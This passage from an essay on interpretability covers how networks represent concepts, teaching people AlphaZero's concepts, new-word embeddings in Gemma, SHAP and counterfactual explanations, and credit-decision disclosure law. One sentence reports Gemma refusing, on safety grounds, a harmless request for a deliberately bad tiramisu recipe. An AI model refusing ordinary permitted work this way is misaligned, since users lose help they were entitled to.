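### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part has to be active when the input is an instance of the concept, and removing or altering the part has to remove or alter the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection checks only the first condition. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. After applying his conditions to the research on image networks, he also concludes that they probably don't store concepts in single units.

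Freiesleben's evidence that networks learn concepts of some general kind is that engineers can adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data. This wouldn't work if the network had learned only the quirks of its original examples. TCAV suggests that some of these concepts are human, and adversarial examples suggest that others are not. Freiesleben speculates that the concepts useful for prediction alone probably include many more that people don't use than that they do. He has no count to support this, and none of the methods above could provide one.

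The evidence against storage in single units is more direct. It includes the weak overlaps, the 37 airplane units, and experiments in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos changed how strongly training favoured units that respond to only one class. Discouraging such units could improve a network's accuracy, while encouraging them reduced it. If networks depended on having one unit per concept, the opposite should have happened.

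A concept spread over many units can still be a human concept, so the spread doesn't prevent translation. TCAV, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens all look for directions across a whole layer. The "rabbit" concept in the poem comes close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, although it doesn't belong to any single unit. It was present in the activation when the model was planning the rhyme, and changing it changed the rhyme about half of the time. Engineers can also force a network to keep human concepts in separate units, as in concept bottleneck models, but they need examples already labelled with those concepts.

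Freiesleben leaves open whether people could understand the non-human concepts. None of these methods can settle that, because they search for descriptions in terms people already have, not terms people could learn.

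## Teaching people a network's concepts

People can also learn new categories. A lender could teach its loan officers to recognise the applicants its network rejects, instead of looking for an existing word that describes them.

### Borrowing a meaning

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways of dealing with a system whose outputs have alien content, meaning content that no human concept matches. People can use the nearest content of their own (bridging) or adopt the system's (integration).

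People can connect a network's concept to a human one that is similar or partly overlaps with it, just as a description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows. If they can't find one, they can ask what function the network's concept serves and find something of their own that serves the same function. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so someone who used only statements could not translate it. But if she took it to mean "I am in pain", she would still interact well with people who say it.

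For example, "overstretched" works as a translation of the invented credit network's "risky" for applicant A but not for applicant B. A loan officer can use the word safely only if somebody has compared it with the network's decisions and listed the cases where the two don't match.

Integration requires a new word, such as "gloobish", and the machine's usage determines what the word applies to. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two versions. In semantic deference, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". People can adopt such a word immediately, but they learn nothing from it. In metasemantic deference, the machine's usage determines which property the word stands for but isn't part of the word's meaning. A child learns "gold" from adults in roughly this way, and her word means gold, not "whatever adults call gold".

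Cappelen and Dever want metasemantic deference but doubt it is easy to achieve. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more about the subject, and a machine may not know anything. The habits by which people pick up meanings from one another may also fail between a person and a machine.

A person can successfully defer to a network about a concept without understanding it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, though his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. A loan officer who defers to the network is in a similar position. She can count the gloobish applicants, discuss them with colleagues and find out whether they default more often. But she can't recognise one without running the network, and she doesn't know what being gloobish involves. To understand the concept, she has to learn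 to sort applicants herself.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a network's concepts used chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack.

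They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of a layer's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and another that it rated as worse. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the internal states after t moves of the better and the worse line, they looked for the v that solves

minimise Σ |v_i|, subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

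The concept must be at least as strongly present in the better line at every step, and minimizing the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of v at zero. A vector of all zeros also meets these conditions, so a working version has to exclude it. For plans that succeed by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines that branched off later, so fewer vectors met the conditions.

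To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
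- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in which AlphaZero's internal states vary, first using positions from human games and then positions from its own. They kept v only if its own games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

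The novelty filter compares games, which don't fully show what people know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

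| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept.

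Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts once, eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. It still probably isn't luck, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

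It is also unclear what caused the gain. The researchers also trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions as a control, but they had no control group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although they argue that players at this level do so anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts. A grandmaster may also have every concept she needs but miss a move because she can't calculate far enough ahead. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. A study of four players can show that people sometimes get better at predicting AlphaZero after a few examples, but not how often this would work or whether the players acquired the particular concepts that the researchers had extracted.

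If the grandmasters did acquire the concepts, they did so without a description. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the shared idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. That description fits many good chess moves, and they admit that the link between the two puzzles may not be clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

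### Coining words for machines

Hewitt and colleagues cite the chess study as evidence that a concept can be alien and still learnable, and propose coining words for such concepts. A new word saves repeating a long description and can be combined with other words. It also helps people avoid assuming that a machine's category is the same as the nearest human one. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather label its category something like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from the human one.

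Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any such concept with existing words, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good argument for coining words, but it undercuts the claim in their paper's title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary".

Their method gives a language model a new word. Such a model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers add a word w, use it in instructions, and pair each instruction x with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. They then adjust only the new embedding E_w:

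minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

The loss L falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Every other weight stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In two of the experiments, a new word conveyed a human concept to the model. Gemma, an open model from Google, nearly always answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. Even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. When the request included a new word for diversity, the guesses varied much more.

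Another experiment tried to convey a machine's concept to humans. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to requests for "extremely good" answers in this new sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This reveals something about Gemma's standards, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But people learned this by reading the responses and describing them in ordinary English.

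### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma new words for seven concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, then asked it to describe the words. They used 2,100 training examples for each concept, none of which described the concept. Yet when asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma described responses with missing words and truncated sentences, "like a digital shrug".

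A model can make up such an answer, so the researchers tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the new word. They measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

(score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

They tried single-word synonyms and longer descriptions that a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed.

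| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long descriptions often worked about as well as the words themselves. But a description can pass this test without being useful to people. In an early trial with single-sentence answers, one of Gemma's synonyms was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The phrase also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. A person told that the new word meant "lack" would not know that it referred to short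 answers. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

Some of the odd synonyms may reflect where the new embeddings started more than anything the training added. Each new embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

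A description can also produce the right score without stating the concept correctly. The description of the concept "wrong answers" suggested replying with a random word or a string of characters. Following it produces answers even more wrong than the training examples, but many wrong answers are fluent and complete. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned.

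People already had all seven concepts, so the descriptions were easy to check. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for responses that are more probable than a reference answer according to a Gemini model. People can calculate whether a response qualifies, but the calculation only identifies the members of the category without describing what they have in common. With the new word, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it was given five examples instead. So a word can give people control over a category that they have no ordinary description for.

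### Learning to recognise a bad risk

A lender could repeat the chess study with its loan officers by showing them applications its network had refused and then testing them on new ones. The officers might well learn to predict the network's decisions. In chess, that would be very useful because AlphaZero's moves win games. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. In lending, matching the network's answers shows only that an officer can imitate it. If the network is wrong about B, a well-taught officer will be wrong about her too, and if both refuse her, the lender is unlikely to discover the mistake.

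B is in a worse position than the grandmasters, who had decades of training, a dozen or more examples and time to study each one. She has only her own file, and privacy alone would stop the lender from showing her other applicants' files. If the lender tells her that she is gloobish, she can't check whether the label rests on a mistake in her records or work out what to change. A judge who hears that a defendant is gloobish can't decide how to weigh that against the defendant's steady job. Where the law requires a lender to give reasons, an unexplained label would hardly count as one.

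People rely on experts who recognise things they can't define, such as a doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill. But others can question the doctor, and a second doctor can examine the patient. An officer who had learned the network's category might also begin to put it into words. She might notice that many of the refused customers have old accounts and rarely apply for credit, test that description against the network, and pass it on to B. The training would then have helped to give B a translation.

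She still might not have a good reason. The grandmasters could not name the idea behind their puzzles, but they could explain why a particular move was strong. One said that White's quiet queen move kept a knight off an important square and protected a pawn. The moves that follow show whether he was right. An officer who recognises B's type at a glance has no comparable evidence unless the lender has records of what similar customers did after borrowing.

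## What an explanation of a decision has to do

The word "gloobish" would be no use to applicant B, but she might not need a full translation of the network's category either, depending on what she wants to do. If she finds another person's debts in her file, she can have the decision corrected without understanding the model. To argue that the lender has the wrong idea of risk, she would first have to know what that idea is.

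### What people need to know

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three things an explanation can do for the person affected: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change next time. They argue that none of these requires explaining the algorithm's internal logic, a claim that is right for some purposes and doubtful for others.

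A person needs to see the inputs to correct a wrong record. If the file gives applicant A's credit use as 0.8 because it includes a card belonging to someone with the same name, she can spot the mistake without understanding the network's hidden units. If the file has hundreds of columns, she would also want to know which ones mattered. She still wouldn't need the network's categories translated, because people named the columns.

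To get a different answer next time, she needs to know which changes would produce one. The lender can find them by running her file through the model with other values, and report them using the same named columns.

Disputing the ground for a decision requires a fuller explanation than improving the next application does. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes applicants who want to make a stronger application next time from those who want to overturn a decision that rested on a flawed premise. B might want to argue that being a quiet customer with an old account has nothing to do with risk, or that it is a stand-in for her age. She can't argue either point unless she knows that the lender counted it against her. Because she is disputing the category itself, she needs a full translation of it.

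An auditor can compare a model's error rates for different groups without translating its categories into human concepts. She can also change one column in thousands of files and see how the scores change. These tests could show that the model treats older customers worse, even if nobody knows which hidden units are responsible. She needs a translation only if she wants to know what pattern the model has learned and whether there is a good reason to rely on it.

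*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between an explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation, which relates the output to a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that a program detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver's interpretation is that she should see a mechanic. The interpretation is enough for the driver because she trusts the light, but B doesn't trust the lender's model, so she may also need to know some of the mechanism.

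### Explanations owed to the public

When a government uses a model to decide about someone, other people also have a claim to an explanation. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can tell that those who hold it have the right to use it and are using it properly. On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and more often about how a system decides than about individual cases. People need to know which rules the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who is responsible for it.

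His example is Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits. The system wrongly applied a rule that averaged people's incomes. Stating the rule was enough to expose the problem, and no one had to interpret a neural network.

Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer an unexplained treatment that works to an explained one that works less well. He replies that clinical trials can test the treatment, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors and share an interest with them. These conditions often don't hold when institutions use models to exercise power. For instance, if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

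Lazar thinks the public doesn't need the technical details of a complex model. But he also asks that a system act on features that really matter to the decision and treat like cases alike. Both demands depend on which cases the model treats as alike. If a benefits agency used a model that grouped claimants as oddly as the credit network groups A and B, citizens could know where the data came from and which official was in charge but still not be able to tell whether the grouping was fair. So his account seems to require more translation than he suggests, at least for categories that decide many cases.

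### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a decision's score among the inputs. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses an idea Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and that of a comparison case, called the baseline.

Let N be the set of n inputs. For any subset S, let v(S) be the score of an imaginary applicant who has A's values for the inputs in S and the baseline's values for the rest. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) gives this as one of several ways to set up the calculation. The attribution to input i is

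φ_i = Σ over all S that leave out i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

One switches the inputs from the baseline's values to A's one at a time, notes how much the score changes when i is switched, and averages that change over every possible order of switching.

Suppose the lender compares A with an approved customer whose u is 0.2, q is 0.2 and a is 0.3. Her account is as old as A's, so account age receives zero. That leaves credit use and recent applications:

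| Values taken from A | u | q | h1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit use only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Applications only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Whichever of the two is switched second raises the score from 0 to 0.8. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each receives 0.4.

A could learn from this that both inputs mattered equally, but not that neither would have raised her score alone. A different model that added 0.4 for her credit use and 0.4 for her applications would produce the same attribution. Bringing her credit use down to the baseline would leave her with a score of 0.4 and another refusal under that model, but a score of 0 under the invented network.

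*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and proposes assigning scores to groups instead. A grouped attribution would give 0.8 to the pair of credit use and applications. This explains A's refusal better, but she still has to work out what the pair means together.

The numbers also depend on the baseline. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, uses results from game theory to show that a class of attribution methods has a unique solution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that people still get different Shapley values for the same decision, because they differ in how they use the model and the training data. If the lender had compared A with a customer who also scores 0 but whose u and q are both 0.5, credit use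 would have received 0.6 and applications 0.2. Neither division is wrong, and A cannot tell which comparison the lender should have made.

Worse, some versions of the method can attribute a substantial part of the score to an input that the model ignores. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives a simple model for which SHAP does this. It can't happen with the single baseline used here, since switching an ignored input never changes the score.

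### Describing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan on an income of £30,000 but would have approved it on £45,000. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the inputs as little as possible, but they think several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful.

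A would have received her loan if her credit use had been 0.55 instead of 0.8, or if her value for recent applications had been 0.35 instead of 0.6. Either change brings her to 0.3, the highest score the lender approves. This is more useful to her than two attributions of 0.4, but it leaves out the fact that the network adds the two inputs together, so she might not realise that lowering each by 0.125 would work just as well.

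B's counterfactual is stranger, because she would have received her loan if her value for applications had been 0.2 instead of 0.1. This means the lender turned her down for applying for credit too rarely. She would be right to find this suspicious, and it gives her something to contest, as Wachter and colleagues would expect. But she still wouldn't know whether the network penalises everyone who seldom applies for credit or only people with old accounts.

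Neither type of explanation names the hidden category. A doesn't learn that the network groups her with people who use a lot of their credit while applying for more, or that the "risky" group also includes people like B.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such advice. One is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. In the paper's example, a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, and he may still not qualify. If he waits for a raise, both inputs improve, and he may qualify with a smaller raise than the lender specified.

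A faces the same difficulty. If she took out a loan elsewhere to pay off part of her card, her credit use would fall to 0.55, as the lender suggested. But if the new application raised q to 0.7, her score would be 0.5 and the lender would refuse her again.

The advice also assumes that different inputs have a common scale. A's two options each involve a change of 0.25, but reducing a card balance by a quarter of its limit may be much harder than waiting for old applications to drop off her record. A lender can rescale the inputs by how much they vary among its customers, but this doesn't measure how hard each change would be for A.

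Barocas and colleagues also point out that counterfactuals leave out the rest of a person's life. If A empties her savings to reduce her credit use, she may get the loan and then be unable to pay for a car repair. The last assumption they identify in counterfactuals is that the model is stable, gives only two outcomes, and always responds to an input in the same direction. The invented network does not always respond to q in the same direction, since a customer with u at 0.6 and a at 1 gets a loan only if q is between 0.2 and 0.55. If the lender tells her that her q of 0.1 is too low, she might apply for credit so often that it refuses her because q is too high. The lender might also retrain its model while she is following the advice.

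A lender could deal with some of these problems by giving applicants more counterfactuals, or by letting them try out changes themselves. But Barocas and colleagues note that this would eventually reveal the model, which many firms want to keep secret. If the lender gives only a few counterfactuals, it decides which facts the applicant sees, and its interests may differ from hers.

### Attributions that disagree

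Different attribution methods often give different accounts of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had often come across disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on several models and sets of data. One network used seven facts about each defendant, such as age and number of prior crimes, to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, would rate the defendant as high-risk. (The network therefore imitated COMPAS's ratings and was not COMPAS itself.)

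In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German set of credit records with 20 inputs, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. Some pairs agreed consistently, but the methods in them were closely related.

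In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of attributions for the defendants to people with machine learning experience and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is worrying because the same people may choose the explanation that a defendant or a judge sees.

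Two methods can disagree and both be correct, as B's refusal illustrates. Against the first baseline used for A, B's value for applications has a Shapley attribution of +0.05, because it is lower than the baseline's and this adds slightly to her score. Another common method takes the slope of the score at B's own values. For applications the slope is −1, because raising the value would lower her score. The attribution measures the effect of B's difference from the baseline, while the slope measures how her score would respond to a small change in her value. A practitioner who reads each as "the direction in which this input counts" will see a contradiction.

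*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods give more similar explanations of their outputs. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Agreement would also be a poor reason to change a model used to decide who gets a loan.

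### Attributions that mislead

People often use an attribution to guess what would happen if an input changed, but the guess can be wrong. Suppose the credit network refuses a customer, C, whose u is 0.6, q is 0.6 and a is 1, giving her a score of 0.4. The lender compares her with an otherwise identical person who has made no recent applications, so his q is 0, and his score is 0.5. C's applications therefore receive an attribution of −0.1, which makes it seem that they helped her and that a few more might get her the loan. But raising q to 0.7 would increase her score to 0.6, while lowering it to 0.5 would reduce her score to 0.2 and get her approved.

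Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score over the baseline cases.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, the attribution to an input depends only on its own effect.

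Suppose someone looks at an attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls as q increases. Let her specificity be the lowest probability, over all the models whose score rises, that she correctly answers "rises". Let her sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the models whose score falls, that she correctly answers "falls". Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has 0.5 for each, so she already reaches this limit.

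To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues take one model whose score rises near the person's values and one whose score falls there. They then change how both models behave far from those values until the attributions are identical. Anyone who sees only the attribution can't tell the two models apart. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods work.

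The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might still be a good guide to the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and a related method performed close to chance at identifying which direction of change would raise a network's output. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did better on tables of records, but on images every method performed close to chance.

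Much of this would not matter to a lender with its own model, because it can change C's applications, rerun the model and check the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated testing once someone has a definite question. Their results are a reason not to rely on one particular summary of a model, but they don't show that the model's behaviour is unknowable. They matter more to C, who may receive only the summary.

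### Helping someone judge the model

Loan officers and judges often see a model's output and then make the decision themselves. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them notice when the model is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation can't do this by itself. The usual explanations come entirely from the model, so they contain no information about the right answer beyond the model's prediction. To find errors, a person needs some knowledge of her own.

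Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the label "sports". But the alien can't judge whether that association makes sense, so it can't tell when the model has made a mistake.

People who do know something about the task can use an explanation to check whether the model used relevant information and whether it used that information sensibly. An officer who sees that the model counted B's old account against her will probably suspect an error, because lenders usually regard a long history as a good sign. The officer couldn't react this way if she were told only that h2 was active. This is a strong argument for translation, because people can apply what they know about borrowers only to reasons they understand.

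Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and which of the two inputs supposedly mattered more. For one group, the inputs were labeled "feature A" and "feature B" instead of by name. This group agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that saw the real names.

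The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It measured agreement with artificial predictions, half of which contradicted what most people would expect, so it can't show that participants who knew the names made better decisions. It does suggest that people are more likely to agree with a prediction when they can't understand the grounds for it.

A second comparison separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Among people who thought education mattered more than age, 91% accepted a plausible prediction when the explanation highlighted education. A slightly smaller share, 84%, accepted the same prediction when the explanation highlighted age.

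Human knowledge can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues mention a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This was partly a fluke, because the fake reviews in the data were all about hotels in Chicago. But people who invent a review are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, so they may name the city instead. An officer who dismissed B's refusal as absurd might likewise overlook a real pattern.

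### The comparison with human reasons

People may not meet these demands either. Lipton notes that people may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. A loan officer might refuse B because she dislikes B's accent, yet sincerely say that the reason was B's short time in the job. Her explanation is post hoc too, and it isn't faithful. If we accept such reasons from officers, it seems unfair to hold explanations of a network's decisions to a higher standard.

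Lazar rejects this pessimistic view of human reasoning, but his better reply holds even if the view is correct. An institution can state which procedure it followed, what evidence it considered, what rationale it gave and how it decided similar cases. It can do this without knowing an officer's private thoughts, and an institution that uses a model could provide the same information.

Another reply is that human reasons at least use shared concepts, and other people can question them. If the officer refuses B because she has not been in her job long, B can produce an old contract, ask why time in a job matters, or point to someone the officer approved after only a month at work. If one of these challenges succeeds, the refusal loses its stated justification, whatever caused the officer to refuse. Having given the reason once, the officer will also find it harder to ignore in the next case.

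This reply favours people less clearly than it seems to. A can also understand the terms in "Your credit use contributed 0.4", but nobody has claimed that heavy credit use combined with new applications is a good reason to refuse her. The lender could make that claim, but it would first have to know that the network relies on the combination, and then defend the claim with evidence about borrowers.

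An explanation in shared concepts can also hide the real cause of a decision. A loan officer who dislikes certain accents can find a respectable reason for every refusal, and questioning her about one case may never expose the pattern. An auditor would have to compare many of her decisions, as with a model. The network is easier to examine in this respect, because the lender can run B's file again with a single value changed.

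## Reasons for refusing credit

A lender in the United States that refuses an applicant credit must tell them the main reasons, whatever kind of model it used. In the European Union, applicants can ask how an automated system reached its result. Lenders usually answer with short standard phrases, which can omit or even contradict what the network computed.

### What American lenders must disclose

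The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse an application, close an account or turn down a request for a higher limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must name the principal reasons and can't just tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

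The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, gave more detailed rules for these reasons in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The reasons must be factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, or tick the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason isn't listed. However, it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". If a scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, "age of automobile" is a sufficient reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

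Naming factors requires much less than translating a category. A lender whose network uses a category nobody understands could still comply if it can accurately say which named inputs mattered most. "Age of oldest account" would probably be a lawful reason for refusing B. She could check the date against her own papers, and Congress intended such reasons partly to help people correct mistakes. But she would almost certainly assume her account was too new, when it is actually as old as the scale allows.

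The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second list. A lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, which often comes from a credit bureau, whereas the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, so one list can't replace the other. If B has an excellent bureau score and the lender still refuses her based on its own network's output, the key factors may be trivial matters that played no part in the refusal. The FCRA's notice duties are also broader than ECOA's, as the CFPB (2023) noted, because they bind landlords, employers and insurers who act on consumer reports.

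### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB addressed models too complex for the lender itself to understand. It concluded that a lender may not use such a model if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that a lender using a complex model cannot rely on a sample form's checklist when the listed reasons do not accurately describe the real ones (the question is reproduced in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). In one of the CFPB's examples, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

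The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it wanted to issue guidance only when this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It also said that some past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but did not single out these two circulars, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or Regulation B, which are binding law, so lenders must still give specific reasons, though they have less reason to fear that the CFPB will check.

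*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm's account, lists three changes to the regulation that took effect on 21 July 2026: the end of the "effects test", a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new restrictions on special-purpose credit programmes. None of the three alters the duty to give reasons.

The end of the effects test still matters to B. The test let people challenge a practice that harmed a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. KPMG (2026) reports that the CFPB now takes the view that ECOA does not cover unintended effects. If an auditor found that the network's penalty for old accounts fell mainly on older customers, that finding alone would not establish discrimination under the new rule. More would then depend on the reasons lenders give to individuals, but B would find it hard to notice a pattern because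 she sees only her own letter.

### What Europeans can ask

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

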